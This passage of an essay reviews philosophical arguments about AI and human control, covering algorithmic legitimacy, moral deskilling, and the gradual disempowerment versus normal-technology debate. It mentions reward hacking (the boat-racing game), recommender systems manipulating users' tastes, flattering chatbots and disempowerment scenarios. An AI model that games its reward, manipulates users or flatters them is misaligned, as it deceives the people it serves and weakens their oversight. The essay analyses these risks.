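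Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes are what make decisions legitimate, and some group is better at reaching them, then that group apparently ought to rule. Danaher replaces the group with software. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. Officials may have good reasons for this reliance, since the software is faster and more accurate than they are.

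Danaher illustrates the process with Amazon's warehouses. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products end up side by side. Workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots their route. Danaher fears the same will happen in public administration. He thinks taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors a model uses to pick out likely evaders, not just know that it picks them out.

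He considers dismantling such systems but doubts that it would work or be worthwhile. They are everywhere, and people have stopped noticing them. An understaffed tax agency can also use them to catch evasion that its employees would miss, and careful designers may be able to build a system with less racial bias than the officials it replaces, although software can also copy those officials' bias. Getting rid of an opaque system might therefore make decisions worse and less fair.

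Danaher considers ways to keep the systems and still involve people. The most obvious is human review, but a reviewer can't check reasoning that no human can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, most citizens would still need experts to explain them, so the problem of epistocracy would return. Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but even the cleverest human couldn't follow a process with billions of components. Some activists suggest that citizens record officials in return, but recordings wouldn't show them how an algorithm works.

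His last option is to give everybody an AI assistant that can interpret the other systems. He objects that governments and large companies would still have far more data, and that most people would depend on whoever built the assistant and might defer to it. In chess at the time, teams of people and computers played best, but top players could weaken their teams by overruling the computer too often.

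This option has changed the most since 2016. A benefit claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain the rules in plain language at any hour. But she has to trust another company's intermediary, and the chatbot can't explain a scoring rule that the agency keeps secret. Danaher doesn't rule out that a combination of remedies could work, such as a legal ban on uninterpretable systems and a much better-informed public.

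How pessimistic to be depends largely on what citizens need to understand. If Lazar's procedural explanations are enough, governments can provide most of them by disclosing more. Danaher asks for more insight into the factors behind a decision, which some useful systems may be unable to provide.

### Expertise, judgment and contact inside institutions

Rights of appeal and review also need competent people to run them. Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI wears down the people and working relationships on which courts, universities and the press depend. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as medicine, as distinct from an organisation such as a hospital. In their account, institutions keep their legitimacy because people in known roles answer to one another and revise the rules as circumstances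 change.

Hartzog and Silbey expect the damage to happen in three ways. Staff hand skilled tasks to software that looks more reliable than it is, so their skills fade and they spend their time fixing its mistakes. Automated decisions remove moments when someone would have stopped to think, objected or taken responsibility for a moral choice. And people who deal with software instead of colleagues have fewer chances to build the trust that honest disagreement requires.

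A caseworker who used to ask a senior colleague about odd claims might now rely on a risk score. Even if claimants get the same decisions as before, the colleague no longer hears about the odd claims, so she may not notice when a rule stops making sense. The caseworker also gets less practice at judging such claims. Ten years later, the agency may still have an appeals office, but its staff may never have decided a hard case without the score.

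Hartzog and Silbey say that using AI as its designers intended damages civic institutions, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". This is much stronger than saying that AI can cause such damage. It implies that institutions won't learn to use AI differently, although Hartzog and Silbey consider the ability to adapt to be institutions' greatest strength. They would answer that AI weakens this ability by removing the conflict and reflection through which institutions change. Whether AI damages institutions faster than they adapt is an empirical question that can't be settled from the software's design alone.

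The AI critic Gary Marcus admired Hartzog and Silbey's article but, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, suggested adding the word "Generative" to its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches and not to every possible AI. The narrower title would leave out part of their target, since the article also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, public trust in institutions has fallen year after year. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence against AI unless researchers could separate AI's effect from the older decline.

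### Opaque officials, willing users and good results

Human officials often don't know why they reached a decision, and the reasons they give may be invented afterwards. One objection is therefore that if legitimacy requires explanations, human government lacks it too. Lazar replies that an agency can give the explanations he wants without knowing an official's private thoughts, by showing what evidence she used, what reasons she recorded and who appointed her. The same standard applies to software, which may sometimes meet it better than people do. Danaher grants that citizens already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, but he regards this as a compromise that governments should try to reduce.

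Companies can also argue that their users are free to leave. Lazar answers that staying counts as consent only if people have a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two badly governed platforms authorises neither. Leaving also doesn't free people from a platform's effects, since even someone who has never had an account lives under the government that its users help to elect. The companies' argument is stronger for a hobby forum, which people can easily quit, and Lazar agrees that the standards should depend on the stakes. He thinks today's intermediaries clearly have less power than states, but enough that they should have to meet demanding standards.

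Other critics hold that good results are enough. A patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts this in medicine, where trials can verify the results, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Those conditions are often missing when AI helps govern. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts that he will be arrested again, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

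Lazar also thinks that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Anyone who judges governments purely by results will reject this claim, and no example is likely to change their mind. But they still need a way to tell whether the results are good, and a secretive ruler is a poor source of that information.

### Justifying the power instead of abolishing it

Lazar thinks that the governing power of AI intermediaries can be justified, and that societies should not simply abolish it. In his view, people gain too much from these systems to give them up. Somebody also has to stop users from cheating and harassing one another, and the intermediary is often in the best position to do so. He thinks designers could also use this power to change unjust social patterns that have resisted reform for generations. But he says that the power and fortunes of some leading figures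 in technology have no place in a just society.

An elected parliament could give the platforms some of its own authority by regulating them. Lazar supports regulation but thinks it solves only part of the problem. Companies would still make daily decisions about their users within the law, and users in other countries would have had no vote on that law. He wants platforms to allow resistance, including protest against the company itself. If people can resist without much personal sacrifice and choose not to, he takes that as a sign that they accept the company's rule to some degree.

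Jørgensen would begin with the rights of the governed rather than the credentials of the ruler. This approach also covers harm that no single ruler intends, such as when many separate decisions together exclude a group. She borrows the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea of a right to the city, which lets residents change the spaces they live in as well as use them. The equivalent on a platform would be real influence over choosing and revising the rules. Lazar and Jørgensen do not specify what kind of assembly or vote could give that influence to billions of people in different countries.

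## The view that relying on AI weakens moral attention

A caseworker who relies on a risk score gets less practice at judging unusual claims. Some philosophers fear that people will similarly become less skilled at moral attention to others' needs in private life. People who let software choose what they look at, and perhaps what they say in reply, may become worse at noticing those needs themselves.

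### Attention in Weil and Murdoch

The idea goes back to the French philosopher and activist Simone Weil, who died in 1943. *Reflections on the Right Use of School Studies* (Weil, 1951) argues that the main purpose of schoolwork is to train attention. In Weil's view, a pupil who struggles with a geometry problem for an hour and fails has still made progress, because the effort will help her attend to other things later, including God and people in pain.

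Weil used "attention" to mean holding back one's own ideas until the thing one is attending to becomes clear. She contrasted this with the strained concentration of pupils who, when told to pay attention, frown and hold their breath but can't say two minutes later what they were attending to. Attention to people means being able to ask "What are you going through?" and to see the sufferer as a particular person, not as a specimen of the unfortunate. She thought this ability was very rare, and that pity and a warm heart couldn't replace it.

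The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch borrowed the idea, dropped its religious basis and put it at the centre of ethics in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, she understood attention as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her best-known example is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds his wife, D, brusque and childish but is too well-mannered to show it. Murdoch then supposes that D has moved away or died, so nothing M does can affect her.

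M admits that she is snobbish and jealous, and tries to look again at the D she remembers. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than juvenile. M's outward conduct hasn't changed, but Murdoch thinks she has done something morally good. *Iris Murdoch's Moral Attention as an Idea of Philosophical Synthesis* (Flanigan, 2025) describes this work of looking again as endless, because other people are always more complex than anyone's picture of them.

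Murdoch thought moral attention requires more than accuracy. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, reads other people's vanity very well and uses what he sees to hurt them. But people have to notice distress before they can decide to help. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote. She mostly blamed fantasy and self-absorption for what people fail to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises her for saying little about social causes such as stereotypes. Software that selects what people see would be another outside influence.

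Attention also matters to the person who receives it. In *The Ethics of Attention*, Caprioglio Panizza (2022) describes a young woman who had slept rough in London for 18 months and told a journalist that the worst part, worse than the cold, was "not being seen".

### Schuster and Lazar's argument

Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, apply these ideas to recommender systems, which predict what each user will engage with and rank posts, videos and products accordingly. They first argue that how well people direct their attention depends on what they attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. For example, a swimmer who sees a child struggling in shallow water might keep half her mind on her lap time, have to force herself to concentrate, or watch only because she is the babysitter and fears a lawsuit. She does the right thing if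 she saves the child, but in each case her attention falls short.

People can owe one another attention even when it makes no difference to the outcome. A babysitter who stares at her phone all evening is negligent even if the child sleeps soundly. Schuster and Lazar extend this to citizens and suggest that Americans owed it to each other to pay proper attention to the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

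They next argue that directing attention well is a skill. It has standards, it improves with practice, and people's tools shape it. A bicycle mechanic learns to see worn gear teeth where a novice sees only metal. A child who stares at a woman in a wheelchair learns from corrections and irritated looks how to attend to her respectfully. Weil's own view fits this account less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simone Weil* notes that her kind of attention often arises more spontaneously than a virtue built by habit, although she also thought it required a long apprenticeship.

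Skills fade without use. A driver who relies on Google Maps is more likely to get lost when his phone dies. People also become poor supervisors of tasks that a machine usually does well, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983. Drivers of partly automated cars stop watching the road closely and fail to take over when they need to, sometimes with fatal results. Schuster and Lazar see no reason why attention should be different. According to 2023 figures they cite, the average internet user spent more than six and a half hours a day online, and recommender systems chose much of what those users saw.

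These systems also serve the platforms' main purposes of keeping users engaged, selling advertising and collecting data. A woman may click on gossip about a forgotten film star before she reads a depressed friend's post about her divorce, even though she cares far more about the friend. The software learns from the click, and it may also learn to favour outrage, because moralised posts tend to get more engagement whether or not they deserve it.

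Schuster and Lazar also see a problem with reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by trial and error to earn a reward. When OpenAI used it to train software on a boat-racing game and rewarded points, the software steered in circles, hitting the same objects repeatedly, and never finished the race. A recommender system rewarded for long-term engagement might likewise learn to shift users' tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy.

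Giving AI systems better goals would stop them from misdirecting people's attention but wouldn't restore the practice of moral attention. Even if a feed always showed the right posts, a user who forgot a friend as soon as the posts stopped would not be attending to that friend for the right reasons. Schuster and Lazar accept that a person can use a feed to keep up with a friend because she cares about that friend, and such a person would notice if the friend went silent.

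Advertisers and politicians competed for attention long before feeds existed. Schuster and Lazar reply that a recommender system can target one person's weaknesses and still reach a whole population, a point similar to Lazar's comparison of software with brokers and laws. This is a good reason to expect recommender systems to influence people more than earlier advertising and politics did, but it doesn't show how much skill in moral attention anyone has lost.

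### Moral deskilling

Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, named this kind of loss "moral deskilling". She borrowed "deskilling" from sociologists, who had studied how machines reduced the economic value of machinists' and artisans' skills while creating demand for new skills in engineering and office work. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice.

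Vallor's examples are automated weapons, social robots and new media. On media, she cites a 2009 experiment by Ophir, Nass and Wagner, who found that people who habitually followed several streams of information at once were more easily distracted. But easily distracted people may be more likely to form that habit. Vallor thinks technology could build moral skills as well as weaken them, though market and cultural forces weren't pushing it that way when she wrote.

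Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disagrees with her about the source of the damage, arguing that technology is most likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do, and less likely to do so by preventing individuals from developing the right traits. A benefits office could become unable to respond to hardship even if its caseworkers remained as perceptive as ever.

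The argument applies less clearly to chatbots, which Schuster and Lazar discuss mainly as a possible remedy. Green expects people to lose skill as they delegate moral decisions to AI, unless they make an effort to keep it. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan on "moral automation" in welfare, policing and recruitment, treats this loss of skill as an open question. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a personal message may not be delegating a decision.

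### An apology

Suppose a man jokes at a family dinner about his sister's failed café. She goes quiet, then ignores his messages for a week. He tells a chatbot that he upset her with a joke about her business and asks it to write a sincere apology. The draft is good. It admits that the joke was unkind and makes no excuses. He changes one word and sends it.

He noticed that she was hurt, or he wouldn't have asked for help, but he may not have worked out why. Perhaps she could have laughed off the joke if he hadn't made it in front of her in-laws, or if he had ever asked how she was coping. The chatbot's draft is based only on what he typed, so it apologises for the joke. If he had written to her himself, he might have found the real offence after writing a few bad sentences. Weil describes writing as waiting for the right word while rejecting inadequate ones. If he had typed "sorry if you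 were offended" and seen that it wouldn't do, he would have begun to think about what he did.

He also avoids some discomfort by having a chatbot draft the apology. Weil told students to look slowly at the exercises they had failed, without making excuses, because most people glance at a bad mark and hide the page. If he spent half an hour writing the apology himself, he would have to keep thinking about his mistake, whereas with a finished draft he can stop after two minutes. A chatbot that tends to flatter its users could make the mistake even easier to ignore.

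On the other hand, he might have sent nothing without the chatbot. Some people freeze, or write so stiffly that their apologies sound like accusations. Someone writing in a second language may know exactly what she did wrong and lack only the words. If the draft leaves out an explanation the man had planned to include, he might even realise that the explanation was an excuse. His sister also hears from him this week instead of next month. But she has less reason than usual to take the apology as a sign that he had thought about her.

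### If only the wording is delegated

Murdoch's own example suggests that people can safely delegate wording. D never hears from M, so moral attention can't depend on composing a message. The man could give the situation all the attention it needed on a walk, before he opened the chatbot.

For many people, though, writing is when they do that work. Approving a draft is probably worse practice than writing one, just as watching a car steer itself is worse practice than driving. The sister's reply also teaches him less. Schuster and Lazar think people learn to attend well partly from how others react, but if she replies warmly to sentences he didn't write, he mostly learns that the chatbot's sentences worked.

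People who ask a chatbot to write an apology before working out what they did wrong may miss the practice in moral attention. They keep most of that practice if they work it out first and ask only for help with the phrasing. Few people apologise in writing often enough for this to change their character, so the worry becomes serious only if they also start with a chatbot when handling condolences, quarrels and bad news.

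The argument also depends on whether a loss of moral attention in one setting spreads to others. Schuster and Lazar concede that moral skill may be tied to particular circumstances, so that a parent attends well to his own children and badly to strangers. Yet they expect habits formed on feeds to affect people's attention offline. These claims are hard to reconcile unless bad habits spread more easily than good ones. That is possible, but their main support for it is an analogy with a sedentary job, which harms general fitness, and they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and correlational. Weil believed that attention carried over from Latin exercises to a neighbour's suffering, but she said people had to take this on faith before experience could confirm it.

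### Software that trains attention

Schuster and Lazar propose an "attention guardian", an assistant built on a language model that would browse platforms for its user. It would ask what she values and read posts in context instead of counting her clicks. It could explain that it is showing her a culture-war post, though such posts usually make her angry, because this one concerns an important referendum. She could then reject that reason, which she can't do when a feed gives none. Subscriptions would probably fund the guardian, so its maker would have less to gain from keeping her online.

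They argue that such an assistant would avoid manipulating its user's preferences because reinforcement learning wouldn't drive it. This is too optimistic because, by their own account, developers already use reinforcement learning to refine language models, partly to make the answers more engaging. They also recognise other obstacles, including hackers who might hijack the assistant and users who might not bother to teach it their values.

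A guardian that chose perfectly could also deprive its user of practice, just as a feed does. Schuster and Lazar answer that the user stays active by discussing the guardian's reasons with it. An apology assistant could similarly ask the man what he thinks hurt his sister most before writing anything. But someone who wants to get an awkward message over with will probably prefer an assistant that doesn't ask.

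### Navigating by the stars

People have given up many skills without much regret. Few travellers can navigate by the stars, but satellite navigation gets them where they are going more easily. If attention to friends mattered only because it leads people to help them, software that flagged every friend in trouble might do better than people, who miss some of them.

Schuster and Lazar think attention is also valuable in itself. A woman who notices that her friend is depressed but tactfully pretends not to may behave exactly like someone who hasn't noticed, but she is the better friend. A sailor who navigates by satellite still reaches the port, whereas a man whose phone reminds him of his sister's troubles hasn't yet cared about them. Schuster and Lazar admit that they can't expect to persuade readers who don't share this intuition.

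A more practical difference is that a sailor whose equipment fails will usually find out that he is lost, while someone who has stopped noticing distress may never find out that he is missing it, and he is badly placed to judge whether software is noticing it for him. Still, the comparison fits some parts of an apology. People have long bought sympathy cards with printed verses, and they would lose little if they could no longer write a graceful opening line.

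### Testing the view

Researchers could test the apology case by randomly assigning people to write difficult personal messages for six months in one of three ways: alone, with a chatbot that drafts immediately, or with a chatbot that first asks what the other person is going through. Each participant would then talk face to face with a friend about something troubling the friend. The friend, who wouldn't know which method the participant had used, would rate how well the participant understood them.

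Worse ratings for the people who got immediate drafts would support the view. Ratings as good as those of the people who wrote alone, or a decline only in prose, would count against it. If the people whose chatbot asked questions improved, Vallor would be right that technology can also build moral skill.

Feeds are harder to study. Researchers could switch some users to a feed that shows friends' posts in chronological order, then see whether they became quicker to notice when a friend was in trouble, especially one who seldom posts. This would require a platform's cooperation, and Schuster and Lazar say that when they wrote, no major platform gave independent researchers enough access to run such experiments. Tests of individuals would also miss the damage that Hovd describes, because an office can stop responding to hardship while everyone who works there still scores well.

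## The view that people and institutions adapt

If a benefits office stops responding to hardship, some claimants will take their cases to a lawyer, a newspaper or a member of parliament. Sceptics think the warnings about AI leave out reactions like these. They expect people who lose something they value to notice, object and organise, and institutions to change their rules in response.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this case in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He examines the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He objects that both rely only on positive feedback loops, in which each change strengthens the trend behind it. Neither includes negative feedback, which counters a change the way a thermostat turns off the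 heating when a room gets warm, so in both scenarios society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition.

This description fits the paper better than it fits everything its authors think. Duvenaud expects people who live on government payments to fight for those payments, but he thinks governments will have a reason to curb these people's power. Jedlička himself notes that the paper assumes AI-equipped security forces would keep a revolution in check. The two sides disagree more about whether resistance would work than about whether people would resist.

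### Belief and protest

People respond to what they think AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their savings and so make it fail. Similarly, people who blame AI for layoffs will be angry at AI even if the company's own bad decisions caused the layoffs. People who predict that AI will take away their influence may also act early enough to keep it, which would make their prediction false.

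He calls the extreme case a social singularity. A technological singularity is a supposed point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. In a social singularity, people expect a technological singularity so strongly that their reaction changes politics and redirects the development of AI, perhaps before such AI exists.

Believing that AI will soon replace people can also hasten the loss of human influence. A government that fires its experts because it expects AI to do their work has lost them even if the forecast is wrong. In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) report that one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence, or AI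 that matches people at nearly everything, would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

Beliefs have more political effect once people organise around them. Marx predicted conflict between workers and factory owners, and movements then used his theory to bring it about. The Luddites, a group of English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's displaced workers may organise better than the Luddites did, because many are highly skilled professionals.

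He also expects some people to organise in defence of AI. Employees of AI companies, their suppliers and others who earn their living from AI could form a well-funded and politically connected bloc of "AI-loyalists". The Luddites only partly support his argument. They show that people resist machines that threaten their livelihoods, but the power loom spread anyway.

### Lock-in and differences between countries

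Early choices about a technology can be hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the move to a single standard. Jedlička expects similar effects from early decisions about what data AI models learn from, which rules they follow and whether outsiders can download the models.

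He uses lock-in to show that politics and accident, as well as engineering, influence how technology develops. But lock-in isn't negative feedback, and it may support his opponents' case more than his own. Once an agency has built its claims software with or without a right of appeal, later governments may find that choice hard to reverse.

Countries also differ in how they respond to AI. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections may help it absorb job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can control the pace of AI and what people hear about it. The United States relies more on voluntary measures. So any disempowerment might not be global or permanent, and countries that handled AI badly could copy those that did better. This is an objection to Kulveit and colleagues' claim of a uniform global drift, but tight state control of AI wouldn't give Chinese citizens more influence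 over the state. Countries that keep people involved may also lose ground to rivals that don't, which is the competitive pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Attachment and reactance

The last two mechanisms work on individuals. People become attached to whatever responds to them reliably, which can include machines. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with home robots that offered touch and warmth but couldn't speak. When the children were apart from their mothers, they used the robots as a source of security. Jedlička expects some people who grow attached to AI to defend it politically.

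Others may rebel. According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening a freedom they value want to restore it. A teenager whose AI tutor watches and corrects her all day might come to hate it and later vote for a party that promises to restrict AI.

However, reactance begins only when people sense pressure. A shopper whose AI agent shows her a single washing machine never sees the ones it rejected, so she has little to rebel against. People may resist an intrusive AI more than a pleasant one, even if the pleasant one influences them more.

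Jedlička concedes that past escapes from technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, and that nothing guarantees another escape if AI is more intelligent than people. A failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He doesn't estimate how strong his mechanisms are or when the corrective ones would prevail, so he shows that the gradual scenarios are incomplete, but not that they are wrong about the outcome.

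### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor think people and institutions will have enough time to correct the problems AI causes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades, with people and organisations still in charge.

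They distinguish several stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People then learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change around them. Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can judge housing benefit claims. A software firm has to adapt it to the forms and rules, and caseworkers have to learn where it goes wrong. A better model could shorten these steps, but parliament may still have to decide whether software can legally refuse a claim.

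*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the pair's follow-up, describes these stages as points of leverage, because AI does good or harm when people use it. It also warns against mistaking access for use. Most doctors in one American survey used AI, but many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian Lee Vinsel reports telling colleagues in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

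Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people have less time to learn to use AI than they had with the early internet. Back then, computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people have to decide whether to use them before they have had much practice. This weakens the comparison with earlier technologies, which were easier to adapt to partly because they started slowly.

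Even if organisations keep control of their software, the public may not control it. A welfare agency could supervise its scoring model closely and still hide the rules from claimants. The argument is therefore stronger against gradual disempowerment than against Lazar's complaint about authority, which concerns the people who control the software.

The two have since put more emphasis on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research group that will study how institutions can cope with advanced AI. They call existing institutions a source of stability, but say they need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who defend existing professions and procedures as if these should never change. On this version of the view, adaptation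 takes deliberate work and could fail.

### Markets, bureaucracies and grain

People have lived under large impersonal systems for a long time. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares AI models to markets and bureaucracies. A price condenses many facts about production and demand into one number, and a government form reduces a family to a few categories. A large language model similarly condenses a vast body of human writing. All three help strangers coordinate but leave out information, sometimes with disastrous results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

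Societies developed editing, peer review and libel law to limit the damage from print, and created deposit insurance and the US Securities and Exchange Commission to limit the damage from markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these safeguards came from long efforts by people inside and outside the systems, worked unevenly and needed constant revision. The precedent therefore gives no reason to wait for AI's problems to solve themselves.

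Adapting can be hard. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators exploited the crude grades by mixing poor grain with just enough good grain to sell the whole lot at a higher grade. Farrell and Shalizi, who take the case from the historian William Cronon, say that farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked technical and was difficult to explain. A claimant with an unexplained risk score has a similar problem, though the farmers at least knew what price they had received.

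Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will give rulers a perfectly obedient state. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by economic statistics, the officials learned to manipulate the statistics. If leaders switch to AI-written reports, officials can doctor the documents that the AI reads. Repression also makes it harder for dictators to predict unrest with AI, because it stops people from showing the behaviour that the software would have to learn from. Both are good reasons to doubt that the state can be automated smoothly, but the first applies only while officials are still there to doctor the documents.

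### What 2026 has overtaken

Some of these arguments rest on descriptions of AI that are out of date. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images", and that AI systems were very far from being able to act on a changing world and learn from what happened. By October 2026, AI agents in a test by the research group Epoch AI were designing and running machine-learning experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Farrell and Shalizi still say that it is a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They could be right about motives, but software that does an official's job unsupervised reduces the state's need for that official even if the software has no motives.

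This weakens the comparison with markets less than it weakens the description of the models. Markets have no intentions either, yet they have transformed societies. But the comparison no longer supports the assumption that AI will remain a tool for passing on what people already know.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide is out of date in saying that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Claude had written 80% of the code merged at Anthropic by May 2026. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding. METR called the estimate substantially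 uncertain, and Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted its most useful evidence.

People still did much of the research. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet* that the best agents in Epoch's test achieved at most 15% of the gains from a training technique devised by human researchers. Kapoor and colleagues asked experts to review research papers by AI agents, and the experts rejected them. But Kapoor and colleagues now take self-improvement seriously, and plan to repeat the test as models improve. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on*, told a machine-learning conference that the normal technology framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs.

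The evidence on adoption is mixed. The 2025 guide emphasized ChatGPT's slow growth from 100 million to 200 million users in a year, but ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster, though the tools dated from early 2025. Generative AI still takes up only a small share of American working hours. Narayanan says on Substack that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need software engineers and release new features only moderately faster.

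### Leverage and time

Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can accept most of this history but deny that it will repeat. The screenwriters' strike put pressure on studios because the studios needed scripts. Chicago's elevator owners had to leave farmers enough profit to keep growing grain. If AI can supply the work, a strike costs the employer much less, and a government can wait longer for protesters to go home. People would still have votes and courts, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these would remain as effective without the leverage people's labor gives them.

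Institutions also need skilled staff to adapt, and Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to wear those staff down. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) adds that this loss can look like efficiency while it is happening, so an institution may not try to stop it.

Adaptation also depends on having enough time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the good safety rules developed in aviation and medicine show only that improvement is possible. If AI's abilities grow faster than people's capacity to control them, institutions can improve every year and still fall further behind. Competition makes this more likely. *Who Can Say No* (2026) describes companies and governments that act in good faith but move faster than any of them thinks wise. In its account, people give up control without anyone seizing it.

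The limits on how quickly AI spreads may not last. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. An AI that could learn a job by doing it and adapt to an office's procedures might remove many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can.

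Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, and he thinks this bottleneck also keeps them in control. Farrell and Shalizi give a different reason for keeping people involved. Officials constantly choose between goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed now and stimulating the economy, and no calculation can find the right balance. AI therefore can't take the politics out of government, but people may still stop making these choices themselves. A minister who finds them tiresome can hand them to software, even though it can't find the right balance either.

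### Evidence that would separate the views

Both sides expect more use of AI, more protest and more regulation, so these would do little to show which side is right. Nor would slow economic gains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that slow gains fit slow adoption, but also fit the start of a "J-curve", in which productivity stays flat while firms reorganise, then rises.

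A better test is whether organised workers can still win concessions once AI can do their jobs. If screenwriters keep their protections through several more contracts even though studios could produce acceptable scripts without them, people have sources of influence that don't depend on being needed. But if protections disappear first in the occupations where AI is most capable, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that people's influence came from being needed.

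Researchers could also compare how long institutions take to correct a known fault with how quickly they hand new kinds of decisions to AI. An agency that takes six months to fix errors but automates another type of claim every three months is adapting too slowly to keep up.

Agencies could test how much they depend on an AI system by switching it off for a week each year. If caseworkers can still handle the claims, even slowly, the agency can probably take the work back. Agencies could also plant errors in the software's recommendations and count how many the staff catch. Counting how often staff overrule the software would be less informative, because a low number could mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking.

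AI companies may provide the earliest test of this view. Narayanan predicts that even fully automating individual tasks won't cause a sudden jump, because people will still have to connect them. When he wrote, the share at the highest level of automation was still 0% on a chart that Anthropic published. His framework will have passed a hard test if that share rises towards 100% and research still depends on people's judgment. But he accepts that the balance between people and AI could break if a company can run the whole process without people and progress accelerates sharply, and he suggests that governments regulate this closed loop directly.

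## The view that AI can give people more control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI. More hopeful writers think AI could give people control they have never had, especially over their governments. Most citizens now have little control over government. Few have time to read a bill or attend a council meeting, so officials hear mainly from those who do and from groups that can pay someone to do it.

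### Cheap expertise

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI could shift power towards ordinary citizens by making expertise easier to get. A voter could ask an AI agent whether the evidence supports a politician's statement, and whether they said the opposite two years ago. Such checks currently take time and skill. If anyone could run them almost immediately, politicians might make fewer dubious claims. Page also cites an experiment in which people who looked into political questions with AI learned roughly as much as people who searched the web.

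His working example is Operação Serenata de Amor, a project Brazilian activists launched in 2016. Its software, Rosie, checks the expense claims of members of parliament and flags suspicious ones for the public to inspect. Rosie saves much tedious work, but it needs access to the claims, and its flags matter only if a journalist, prosecutor or voter acts on them.

Page says this hopeful scenario requires AI that works for the person using it, and competition and transparency that stop AI companies from slanting its answers. Lazar would add that even a company that never slants answers has the power to do so.

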